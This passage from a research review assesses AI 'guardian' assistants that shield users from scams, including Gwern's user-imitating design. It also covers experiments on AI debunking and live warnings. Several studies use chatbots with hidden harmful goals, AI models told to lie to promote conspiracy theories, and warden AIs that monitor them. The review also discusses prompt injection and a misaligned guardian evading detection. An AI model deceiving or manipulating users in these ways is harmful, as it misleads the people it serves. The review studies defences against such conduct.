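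His guardian would start from a model with a wide range of styles and personalities. Training on the user's emails, chats and past sessions would teach it to predict what that person would write. It would keep learning during use through dynamic evaluation, which adjusts the model's weights as new text arrives. Mixing in a little of the old training data should keep the model from losing its general skills.

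The guardian would also ask its user questions. Gwern suggests running several differently trained copies of the model and treating disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. When the copies disagreed about what the user would want, the guardian would ask the user, then train on the answer to avoid asking again. Gwern thinks well-chosen questions can reveal more than years of recorded daily life, because most days are predictable. He already has chatbots draft several possible answers to each question they might ask him, then choose the most interesting question. He would like the questions to become rarer until only a few hard ones remain each day.

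Gwern gives several reasons why such a guardian would be loyal and hard to hijack:

- It has the same values and goals as its user, so there is less room for a conflict of interest between them.
- It has a fixed identity in its weights. It would treat an instruction in an email as something to read and consider, much as a person does.
- It knows what would be out of character. Someone with no reason to send passwords to a Russian address would not do so because a message said to, and neither would a good imitation of that person.
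- It asks when it is unsure.
- It learns from its mistakes, so an attacker could not keep repeating a trick that worked once.

He expects regular upgrades of the underlying model, together with an advantage he believes defenders have, to keep the guardian level with attackers.

The argument about prompt injection is plausible, but Gwern calls it speculation and gives no experimental results. The argument about loyalty is weaker, because a model can predict what Ruth would write without acting in her interest. Gwern himself says today's chatbots may understand what a user wants and still not act on it, and he does not show that training on one person's writing would fix this.

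A faithful copy could also inherit its user's weaknesses. Gwern compares his guardian to a person who does not believe every phishing email, but people believe some of them, and his essay begins with the worry that he will soon be unable to spot a good scam. His great-aunt's daughter can protect her mother because she judges the calls differently. Gwern would presumably reply that the guardian should do what its user would do, only better, because it would not get tired and could spend far longer checking each message. That would help more against attacks that exploit haste than against those that exploit something the user sincerely believes or wants.

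Continual learning brings back Christiano's problem. Over three weeks, Ruth's guardian would train on hundreds of friendly messages between her and Daniel, and its model of what she wants would shift as she changed. By the third week, it might correctly predict that she would share the login. Gwern's design contains a possible remedy. The guardian would keep a permanent, chronological record of everything it learned from, and could be retrained from that record whenever necessary. Ruth could therefore ask for a version of herself from before she met Daniel and have it assess him. Gwern does not propose this use, and one of his principles may discourage it, because he wants the guardian never to steer its user in a way that does not come from the user.

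He also concedes that his guardian would not solve the general problem of aligning AI and probably could not supervise millions of superintelligent systems working on their own. It would still need the user's guidance in a small share of cases. Its values could drift, though he thinks a small drift over one lifetime is tolerable. A model trained on new text can also miss the word "not" and learn the opposite of what a document states, which would be dangerous if the document warned about a scammer.

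It would also be expensive. Gwern estimates that continual learning costs more than three times as much as ordinary use, and that running three copies would cost more than six times as much. He advises designers to plan for over $1,000 a month at 2026 prices and to sell first to executives and researchers. He knew of no acceptable product when he wrote the essay. He planned a prototype for the summer of 2026, trained on about a gigabyte of his own writing and chat logs, which is far more text than most people have.

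### How the designs differ

| Design | What it reads | What it may do | Whose wishes it follows | What it assumes about its own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail agent (Maes and Kozierok) | Mail, and how the user handles it | Suggest actions, or take them above a threshold the user sets | The user's, as shown by habit | Very little, since it only compares stored examples |
| Personal filter (Barnes) | Whatever the user would read or watch | Hide or rewrite content | The user's, with truthfulness as the standard | Developers can train models to be truthful |
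| Guardian angel (Forethought) | Mail, chats, documents, calendar, keystrokes | Warn, ask questions, offer alternatives, alert a third party if the user agrees | The user's stated values and later judgement | The model is reliable and works for the user |
| Rhetoric highlighting and reliability tracking (Forethought) | Texts, the works they cite, public statements | Highlight passages and rate speakers | Any reader's | Outsiders can audit its methods |
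| Copy of the user (Gwern) | Everything available about the user, including answers to its questions | Screen messages, write, and act for the user | One user's, as the model predicts them | Imitating a person's values makes the model loyal |

Some of these tools would hold especially sensitive data. Forethought's proposed coaching tool would keep a psychological map of its user, and Gwern's model would amount to a working copy of the user that an attacker could practice manipulating. Forethought wants to store such data on the user's device where possible. Gwern thinks most people are bad at securing their own computers, and prefers specially protected servers with encryption that prevents even the operator from reading the data. Rhetoric highlighting needs far less private information, but it would miss most of what makes Ruth's situation dangerous.

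The designs also differ greatly in how people could discover that the guardian itself is disloyal. Maes and Kozierok's agent could show the past cases behind each decision, which is much harder for a large language model. Forethought's flip tests let outsiders compare models before anyone relies on them. Gwern rejects public benchmarks for his guardian and has the user judge whether its work is a better version of what they would have produced themselves. A misaligned model that was good at imitation could pass that test easily, and its user would have little reason to look further.

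## Can talking with an AI correct false beliefs?

Most of these designs assume that people will change their minds when an AI shows them they are wrong. Researchers have tested this on thousands of people, mostly with conspiracy theories. A short conversation with an AI weakens belief in them, and in the best-known study the effect lasted at least two months. But the same method can also strengthen false beliefs, and none of these experiments included a persuader arguing against the AI.

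### The first experiments

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then received each participant's reasons and rating, along with instructions to persuade them out of the belief. After three rounds of messages, which took 8.4 minutes on average, participants rated the statement again. They knew they were talking to an AI. A control group chatted with the model about a neutral topic.

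Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second, a drop of roughly 20% from participants' starting level. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Their ratings had not risen again ten days or two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true, 0.8% misleading and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

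The paper's main finding looks sound, though the paper has since needed a correction. *Science* published an expression of concern in 2026. According to Phelan's summary in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. The corrected data they released that September, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190 and still show the 20% drop and its persistence. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had also reproduced the results in two independent experiments (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, 2026).

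The effect was weaker among participants who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, whose belief fell by only about 6 points. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) drew on the published transcripts and found that the most invested participants often resisted, sometimes by treating the AI as a gullible person. "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker," one wrote. The researchers warn that such conversations might strengthen a resistant person's belief, and that an average would hide this. A guardian would face the same difficulty with a user who had fallen in love with a scammer.

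### Evidence does most of the work

*Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. The AI failed to weaken false beliefs only when it had to persuade without presenting any counterevidence. It still succeeded when the researchers told participants that it wanted to change their minds, when it kept its answers short, and when it offered information without otherwise trying to persuade. These results suggest that its success didn't depend only on being polite, patient or apparently neutral.

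Tailoring a correction seems to help when it addresses the person's own reasons for the belief. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. A conversation that addressed the participant's specific claim worked better than a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Adapting the arguments to the participant's values had no detectable further effect.

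Old conspiracy theories are an easy case, because people have spent decades collecting evidence against them. A guardian would often face lies that nobody has investigated. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief in participants' own theories fell by about 7 points more than in a control group, roughly half the effect on older theories. The drop was also about 6 points larger than among people who read a list of 15 checked facts.

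Almost nothing was known about the man who shot Trump, so the AI relied less on facts. It more often asked what evidence would change the person's mind, or pointed out that an unanswered question doesn't prove there was a plot. Ruth's guardian could do the same when it knows little about Daniel, by asking her which of his claims she has been able to confirm.

In 34 conversations, the AI also made a serious error about a recent event, wrongly telling participants that Kirk had not been murdered. A personal AI advisor that relied on its training data could likewise deny true and urgent news, so it needs current sources.

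There is only limited evidence that correcting one false belief protects people from the next falsehood. Two months after the Trump experiment, participants who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of saying that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable overall effect on beliefs about a church shooting a few weeks later.

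### Does it matter that the adviser is an AI?

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that talking with a model lowered conspiracy beliefs by 10 points and other beliefs that most experts reject, such as pseudoscientific claims, by 5 points. They told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, and they also varied whether the model sounded human. Neither change affected how much beliefs fell.

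*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) reports that confidence in COVID-19 conspiracy theories fell by about 7 points when participants knew they were talking to an AI and by about 13 when they believed they were talking to a person, such as a journalist or a trainee social worker. The researchers had expected a larger drop when participants knew they were talking to an AI. Participants saw the supposed human as more neutral and less of a threat to their freedom to decide.

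Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have grown warier of AI and that an AI label matters more when the subject affects them personally. Both would put a guardian at a disadvantage, because it deals with its user's money, health and relationships. An honest guardian must say it is an AI, whereas Daniel can claim to be a man in finance. If the newer result holds more widely, Daniel has an advantage even when his arguments are no better.

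### Vaccines

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could persuade parents to have a child vaccinated against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. The study randomly assigned 1,297 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain to talk with one of two chatbots for three minutes, receive government leaflets, or receive nothing. The chatbots were given each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. Both chatbots increased parents' intention to vaccinate, but neither did so more than the leaflets. After 45 days, the chatbots' effect had disappeared, while the leaflets still had a modest effect. Neither the chatbots nor the leaflets increased the number of children parents reported vaccinating.

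A trial in China had a better result. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, 1,294 parents of schoolgirls had access to a chatbot for two weeks, while 1,377 others received usual care. Of the parents with the chatbot, 7.1% had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the others. The share who consulted a health professional about the vaccine also rose from 17.6% to 49.1%.

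The Chinese parents could return with new questions, and their study compared the chatbot with ordinary care rather than with a well-written leaflet. A guardian is more like the Chinese chatbot, since it stays with its user and can refer them to a human expert. But the leaflet result suggests that, for a common question with a settled answer, a guardian may do as well by showing its user a good public document as by starting a conversation.

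### The same method can promote falsehoods

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether talking with an AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In the experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued for or against it. In most versions, the researchers allowed the AI to lie. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and the share of false claims in the conversations that promoted the theory. Another AI fact-checked the claims.

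| Model | Arguing against | Arguing for | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only true claims | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

On average, then, the truth had no reliable advantage. In the first experiment, though, the AI moved 16% of people by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it promoted the theory. But participants thought the AI that misled them was more informative, more collaborative and better at arguing, and their trust in AI rose more after talking with it. A user's satisfaction is therefore a poor sign that a guardian is telling the truth.

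The instruction to use only true claims cut the misleading AI's effect by about two-thirds and left the honest one's almost unchanged. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, even though it was told to. It often ended up arguing against the theory once it started listing facts. GPT-5.2, a newer model, did this without the instruction to use only true claims. It argued against the theory in most of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

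These safeguards help developers of guardian AIs, who can choose a model that resists orders to mislead. But they don't protect people from an attacker, who can choose a model that follows such orders, as three of the four leading models in the last experiment usually did.

The truthful version of GPT-4o still increased belief in overwhelmingly false theories. It could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them. So a guardian would need to check each of Daniel's claims and also ask what they were meant to prove and what context was missing.

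The experiments also suggest that an AI advisor can help after someone has been misled. After the misleading conversations, the researchers told participants that the AI had deceived them, and a second AI conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19 points, to about 6 points below its level before the misleading conversation. The timing was ideal, though, because the correction came within minutes and the first AI was no longer talking to participants.

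People were also more careful about what they would say in public. When participants drafted a social media post about their theory, the honest AI reduced the share willing to publish a supportive post by 24 percentage points, while the misleading AIs raised that share by at most 9 points. A guardian might use this caution by asking Ruth whether she would be happy to tell her manager about Daniel's offer, although nobody has tested such a question.

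In a pooled analysis of the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. A guardian that earned its user's trust might therefore make that person more receptive to other AIs, including hostile ones, unless the trust was limited to the guardian.

### When fact-checks fail

A personal AI advisor will often have room only for a short verdict. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, and others saw ones by humans. The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones.

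ChatGPT labelled 90% of the false headlines as false, yet its fact-checks did not improve people's discernment between true and false headlines. Human fact-checks improved it by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT did badly on true headlines, confirming 15%, calling 20% false and giving unsure answers about the rest. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT called them false. Belief in false headlines rose by about 9 points when it gave an unsure answer, perhaps because people took "I don't know" to mean that the story might well be true.

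ChatGPT 3.5 is now very old and could not look up the news. Current models that search the web should make far fewer such mistakes, but people may react to the remaining ones in much the same way. A false alarm can make a user distrust an honest message, and an uncertain verdict can make a dishonest one seem more believable. If a guardian cannot check a claim, it should probably tell the user what it looked for and advise waiting before acting on the claim.

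A correct verdict from an AI may not be enough to correct a false belief. *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* (Amaddio, Goebel et al., 2026) found that people's reactions to an automated fact-checker depended on what they already believed. This bias was weaker when the researchers told them that the checker was 97% accurate. Publishing a guardian's real error rate might therefore make its correct warnings more effective, if the rate is low.

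### Correcting a belief and stopping a persuader

In these experiments, the AI that corrected people had no competitor, but Daniel would answer back. He could tell Ruth that her guardian is paranoid, or that its maker has a political agenda. Such an attack could do lasting damage. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, the experiment mentioned earlier, people who saw the AI as biased were also less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again, and trusted chatbots slightly less in general.

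The participants had also agreed to take part, and researchers paid them, but some still quit. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the group that debated their theory, compared with 3 in the group that chatted about cats and dogs and none in the smaller group that read the facts. Ruth might also quit a debate like this, since she can dismiss her guardian with one tap.

Participants also began by telling the AI exactly what they believed and why, whereas a guardian usually has to work out for itself that something is wrong. Ruth is mistaken about Daniel's identity and motives, and she may never put her belief into words. Changing someone's mind takes evidence, and although a language model has plenty about the moon landing, it has none about Daniel, so the guardian would first have to find some.

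A guardian also has to reach its user before the harmful step, and some new tools try to act early. Caltech's *Using AI to Thwart Election Misinformation* (2026) describes one that gives voters accurate information about election rumours in real time, before they believe the rumours. Savat (2026), in *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds*, reports that AI could respond as fast as false stories spread. This is closer to the timing a guardian needs, but rumours are public, so many people can check them, unlike what is said in a private chat.

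The evidence is strongest for a guardian that checks public claims and explains what it finds to a user who wants to know. This would help against an investment pitch built on false statistics, or a chatbot that has spent a month promoting a worthless supplement. The evidence also gives reasonable support for counselling before a slow decision, when the user can spare ten minutes and ask questions, and for helping someone recover from a deception once the persuader has gone. These experiments give almost no support for filtering messages, because participants supplied the false belief themselves. They also provide little evidence about a two-sentence warning that arrives while Daniel is still typing, which is too short for the detailed evidence that made these conversations work.

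## Do live warnings from a second AI protect people?

Live warnings have protected people in short experiments. In two studies from 2026, a second AI reduced a manipulative AI's influence by warning people during the conversation. Live warnings also worked in a third study, but those warnings relied on the manipulative AI's own record of its tactics. It is less clear how much of the benefit depends on the second AI reading the conversation, because in another experiment a general warning shown before a political conversation roughly halved the AI's influence.

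### A private note after each message

Wachowiak and colleagues ran the most direct test. They recruited 120 people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and asked each to make four decisions, each with an AI adviser's help. Two of the four advisers, picked at random, had a hidden goal, and the other two were honest. Some participants had a warden in all four conversations and the rest had none.

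Each round began with a message from the adviser. The warden then read the whole conversation so far and either stayed silent or sent the participant a private note. The participant then replied to the adviser, which never saw the notes. Participants made a decision after 9 to 11 turns, except in the coding scenario, where the assistant asked for one permission after another and participants had to decide along the way.

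The warden was an ordinary model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a page of instructions, while the advisers ran on the stronger Gemini 3 Flash. Its instructions were to warn about tactics such as guilt and false urgency, about suspicious claims, and about pressure that grew after the user resisted. It was supposed to ignore routine requests and keep quiet if its concerns were only speculative.

Without a warden, the hostile advisers got the decision they wanted in 65.4% of conversations. With one, they got it in 30.4%.

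| Decision | What the hostile adviser wanted | Fall in its success with a warden | Effect of the warden when the adviser was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two candidates to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points | It often mistook a discussion of strengths and weaknesses for steering |
| Which files a coding assistant may open | The user's whole home directory | 39 points | Users were less willing to share a folder, but usually offered something narrower |
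| Which plan to present to a board | The riskier plan, with a worse likely result | 38 points | Users chose the better plan more often |
| Which of three funds to invest in | A worse fund that paid the broker a high fee | 45 points | It encouraged some cautious users to avoid the best fund |

The hiring result could be due to chance, since only about 60 people met a hostile adviser in each scenario. But hiring might also be harder for the warden, because no calculation settles which of two candidates with different strengths is better. In the investment task, the warden could point to a calculation, as when it told one participant to stick to the fund with the highest expected value, meaning the best average return. In the coding task, it could point out that a simple website doesn't need access to all of someone's personal files. In the hiring task, it had to judge the adviser's manner.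 In one conversation, it correctly objected to fear-mongering and to the adviser's failure to give evidence the participant had repeatedly asked for. In another, it accused an honest adviser of raising doubts about a candidate just after the participant had expressed a preference for him, which an honest colleague with doubts would also do.

In one of each participant's two hostile conversations, the adviser also received the participant's personality scores and answers to questions about programming, chatbots and investing. This tailoring had no clear effect. The estimates ranged from 19 points less success in hiring to 20 points more in the board pitch, so the study was too small to rule out a useful advantage.

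### What false alarms cost

The warden also made people less likely to take good advice. When a warden was present, participants with honest advisers made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. This estimate is imprecise because it rests on about 240 conversations, and it counts some sensible caution as failure. For example, a participant who pasted in the text the coding assistant needed, instead of opening a folder, lost very little.

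The investment errors are more worrying. Some participants were already anxious about the worst possible outcome, and the warden treated an honest adviser's argument for the option with the best average return as possible manipulation. A guardian that does this strengthens its user's existing bias, and the user is unlikely to notice because the warning fits what they already think.

Half of the advisers in the experiment were hostile. Most advisers outside it are presumably honest, so false alarms matter far more there. If 10 of every 1,000 advisers were hostile and the warden had the same effects as in the study, it would prevent 3 or 4 bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. That could still be worthwhile if the bad decisions cost people their savings and the spoiled ones wasted a few minutes. But if both kinds of mistake were equally harmful, the warden would do more good than harm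 only when at least one adviser in five was hostile.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic for everyday use, because every honest adviser in the study was helping with a decision that someone could get wrong. A warden would have less to flag in a conversation about a recipe. In simulated conversations, the warden sent more than twice as many "high risk" notes about hostile advisers as about honest ones, but fewer "medium risk" notes. A warden that sent only the high-risk notes might therefore raise fewer false alarms but miss some attacks.

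Participants did not seem to mind the errors. On a five-point scale, they rated the warden an average of 3.9 for trust and 3.8 for reliability and competence. But they were new to it and could not easily tell which of its warnings were wrong.

### Showing people the tactics

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, by Smith and colleagues, tested a more elaborate warning on 488 Americans and measured beliefs rather than the decisions measured in the warden study. Each participant chose a topic they were unsure about, such as overwork or whether to trust companies with their data, and asked a chatbot for advice. The chatbot, a version of the one in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, always had a harmful hidden goal. It drew on the same tactics as the earlier chatbot, which the researchers grouped into emotional, cognitive and social pressure.

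All participants saw an ordinary chat for the first three replies. Then 238 of them saw a notice in the middle of the screen, which warned that the chatbot could be manipulative and named the kind of pressure in its latest reply. After a short tutorial, the interface mostly showed just a small tag under each manipulative reply, naming the type of pressure. Clicking on the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might be affecting the reader and what hidden goal it could serve. Users could also open a summary, modelled on a nutrition label, that showed what share of the replies had used a tactic and what a healthier assistant would have done.

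The researchers chose this design after interviewing 12 people who had tried a prototype with a detailed panel open beside the chat. People found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it. They preferred the tags, which took no effort to read. One participant said that when they had felt pushed without knowing how, the tags made the pressure more apparent.

Participants without the interface moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief on a 100-point scale, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Those with the interface also rated the chatbot as less ethical and its advice as more biased. Their intention to follow the advice fell from 4.2 to 3.2 on a seven-point scale, a smaller effect than the one on their ethics ratings.

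The 78% figure is hard to interpret because no group talked to an honest assistant. Nobody knows how far beliefs would have moved in an ordinary conversation about the same topic. The interface also told participants that the chatbot might be manipulating them, so some may have given the rating they thought the researchers wanted.

Warning people during the conversation seems to have worked better than telling them afterwards. At the end, the researchers told everyone about the chatbot's hidden goal. People who were learning this for the first time lowered their opinion of the advice, but they still rated it more favourably and were more willing to act on it than people who had seen the warnings during the conversation.

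### What people did once warned

Few people confronted the chatbot. Smith and colleagues sorted the 1,927 messages that warned participants sent, some of which fitted more than one category:

- 40.5% showed no resistance, and simply answered the chatbot or agreed with it.
- 28.4% disputed the content of the advice, for instance by questioning its logic or explaining why it did not suit the person's life.
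- 24.0% tried to redirect the chatbot, by asking for other options, demanding specifics or refusing a suggestion.
- 7.0% expressed feelings such as disbelief, unease or anger.
- 4.6% challenged the chatbot's motives, for example by asking whether it was trying to manipulate them.

These figures include messages sent before the first warning, so they somewhat understate how much people resisted afterwards. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the harmful belief. This does not prove that arguing back protects anyone, because people who were hard to persuade may have argued more. Still, it suggests that a guardian might work better if it offered its user something to say, such as a request for evidence or for the case against the advice.

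The researchers worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that makes a manipulative conversation feel safe enough to continue. Their participants had to send at least seven messages, so the study could not measure how many would have left. For Ruth, leaving would be far better than debating with Daniel whether he is sincere.

### Labels that could not be wrong

The main limit of this result is that the labels came from the chatbot itself. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a private plan that named any tactic it would use and any hidden goal, and the interface took its labels from that plan. A real manipulator would not share its plan, and the researchers' automated classifier failed to identify the tactics from the conversation alone. The experiment therefore shows what an almost perfect detector might achieve. The chatbot also had instructions to back off when a participant resisted,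 which a determined scammer might not do.

The warden had no such help. It read the same messages as the participant, made mistakes, and still changed decisions. The warden study is therefore better evidence that someone could build a useful guardian from an existing model, though the DISARM study more strongly supports the claim that people will use an accurate explanation when they get one. Only the warden study also tested honest advisers, so the DISARM experiment can't rule out that wrong labels would make people doubt good advice just as readily.

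Poonsiriwong and colleagues provide a useful third result because their animated watchdog used a real detector. They had 150 Americans plan a trip to Paris and research a presentation with a chatbot. Ten of the chatbot's 28 messages contained a planned attempt to steer them, such as flattery or a warmer description of one hotel. Participants went along with 71.7% of these attempts when they had no protection and 53.7% when they had alerts they could dismiss. Half of the unprotected group chose a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative, compared with 13% of those who saw the alerts.

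In the group with dismissible alerts, the detector missed about one of the ten steering attempts per person and raised about four alerts on messages where the researchers had planned no steering. Nearly a third of its alerts were therefore false alarms, but these did not cancel out the benefit. The study does not show how much harm the false alarms did, because the chatbot was manipulative in every conversation.

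When alerts required people to write a reply before continuing, participants still went along with 63% of the attempts, which was not clearly different from having no protection. The researchers had expected this requirement to make alerts work better. Participants who were briefed before the conversation went along with about 60%, a drop that could also be due to chance. With only 30 people in each group, the study cannot show that dismissible alerts are better than the alternatives, but it does not support the idea that more demanding warnings protect people better.

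People who saw the dismissible alerts were no more likely to report that the chatbot had been manipulative. Participants could flag any suspicious message, but 80% of them never flagged a manipulative one. Perhaps those who saw alerts felt no need to flag a message they had already been warned about. Or perhaps the alerts made them hesitate without teaching them to recognise manipulation, in which case they would be no safer once the alerts stopped.

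### Would any warning do?

A guardian AI that reads every message is expensive and intrusive. If a general reminder to be careful worked just as well, few people would need one.

The best evidence for general reminders comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026). In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, an AI tried to change people's minds about housing policy or other political issues. Some participants first read a short notice that AI models can have motives beyond giving accurate information, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side. The notice reduced the change in people's views by 48%. Also telling some participants which position the AI would argue for made no detectable difference.

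The warden cut the hostile advisers' success by 54% in proportional terms, only slightly more than the previous figure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since one concerns opinions and the other decisions. But their similarity raises the possibility that much of the warden's benefit came from reminding people that an adviser may have its own motive.

Wachowiak and colleagues tested this only with language models playing the user. In some simulations, the warden could send only a fixed notice that the conversation was risky. The hostile adviser's success rate was 23 percentage points lower when the warden could instead explain the problem and recommend a response. However, the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than real people did, so the content of a note may matter less to humans.

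General warnings have also failed in several experiments on people. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* describes a study in which a writing assistant suggested biased text. Neither warning people about the bias before they wrote nor telling them about it immediately afterwards reduced the change in their attitudes. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people on AI that flatters its users and agrees with them too readily. The strongest of its three labels warned about the flattery and its effects on relationships and well-being. The labels changed how people saw the AI and made them less dependent on it, but did not make them less susceptible to its influence.

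One explanation is that a general warning works best when people can see that someone is arguing with them, because they can then give the argument less weight and keep their original view. Biased autocomplete and flattery don't look like arguments, because autocomplete suggestions become part of the user's own writing and a flattering AI seems to be taking the user's side. Ruth would have the same difficulty, because Daniel doesn't argue for anything for most of the three weeks.

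In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, "Sponsored" labels barely changed what people chose. This may be because the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so these were on average as good as the others and readers lost nothing by ignoring the label. But in the warden study, the hostile adviser's choice was worse, and a note could help the participant see why.

Specific warnings don't always help either. In *Making Sense of Scams* (2026), 30 people read scam conversations and honest ones that closely resembled them in topic and style. Highlighting words common in scams improved their judgement only slightly compared with no hint. An honest conversation about an investment contains many of the same words as a fraudulent one, so a highlighted word is weak evidence of a scam.

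A good warning probably has to include a fact about the conversation that the user did not know, and suggest what to do next. A general reminder that AI can be manipulative would still leave Ruth with accounts that do not balance. If she reads instead that no one called Daniel works at the firm he named, and that her IT desk is open, she has a reason to stop and another way to solve her problem. No experiment on people has yet compared a specific warning like this with a general reminder in the same conversation.

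General reminders could also make people distrust honest AI. Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's overall trust in AI, but they did not test whether the notice made people ignore an honest AI. In the DISARM experiment, belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell among people who had seen the warnings and barely changed among the rest. This might be a reasonable reaction to a manipulative chatbot, but it would be a problem if it made people distrust their own guardian AI.

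### How long would the protection last?

None of these studies followed up with participants weeks later. That may not matter when a warning only has to prevent a single harmful act. If a warning stops Ruth from sending her password tonight and she then phones the IT desk, it has protected her even if she forgets it within days.

Beliefs are harder to predict. Most of the persuasion described earlier fades within months, so people who received no warning might drift back towards their original views, and the gap between warned and unwarned people would shrink. But a warned person might remember that a source was dishonest and distrust it the next time. An experiment would need to bring back the same persuader to test this.

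The guardian's influence could also wear off. Its detector raised alerts on more than one in five of the messages where the researchers had planned no steering. At that rate, someone receiving 28 messages a day from an honest chatbot would see about six false alarms a day. People tend to stop noticing repeated security warnings, and they would probably stop noticing the guardian's alerts too. A half-hour session is too short to show this effect.

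### What paid sessions leave out

Participants had little reason to want the manipulator to be honest, because they had met it minutes earlier and, in most cases, nothing they cared about depended on its advice. Ruth has spent three weeks with Daniel and likes him, so accepting the warning would mean losing a friend. She may also have dismissed her guardian's warnings several times before, whereas participants had no history with theirs.

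The hostile advisers in the warden study were also not trying to defeat the guardian. They could not see its notes and had no instructions to discredit them. Daniel, by contrast, could tell Ruth in the first week that these new security assistants are always wrong, or ask her to turn hers off because it makes the chat slow.

The participants may also have been unusually careful. Those in the warden study were 30 years old on average, and all had a perfect approval record on Prolific, which they could lose by being careless. They had time to read the notes, while someone with a deadline might not read them at all.

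Short sessions also exaggerate how much influence there is to prevent. In the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, a guardian would have had little influence to prevent, and any of thousands of harmless messages could have triggered a false alarm.

A longer trial in people's own conversations would answer some of these questions. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest releasing their watchdog as a browser extension, so that people would use it for decisions with real consequences. Such a trial would be harder to score. Researchers plan the manipulative advice in a laboratory study, but here they would have to judge whether each conversation contained any.

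## How can a filter tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion?

A filter cannot reliably separate manipulation from persuasion by reading one message. The difference usually depends on things the text doesn't show, such as what the sender left out, what the sender wants, and what the reader would decide with more information. People who read the same conversation often disagree about whether it is manipulative. Because most messages are honest, most of even an accurate filter's alarms would be false unless it also considered the rest of the conversation and who stands to gain.

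Philosophers and AI researchers have defined manipulation in several ways, and examples show best how the definitions differ. Suppose that Ruth smokes, needs a coat and has some savings, and that AI systems send her three messages:

- A health service sends a photograph of a smoker's diseased lung, with an accurate statement of her risk.
- A shop's chatbot tells her that she has a wonderful eye for quality and that only the dearer of two coats does her justice.
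- An investment firm lists the six years in which its fund beat the market and leaves out the nine in which it did not.

### Reason, secrecy and trickery

One common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. If "bypassing" means that the influence never enters a person's deliberation, hardly anything counts as manipulation, not even a guilt trip, and all three of Ruth's messages are acceptable. If it means any influence other than reasons and evidence, the photograph and the flattery are manipulative, but so is dressing up for a job interview. The investment list is acceptable under either definition because it gives Ruth something to reason about. Some philosophers therefore argue that manipulation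 uses a person's reasoning but makes it worse, which would make the list manipulative. They have not agreed on which reasons matter, such as moral or self-interested ones.

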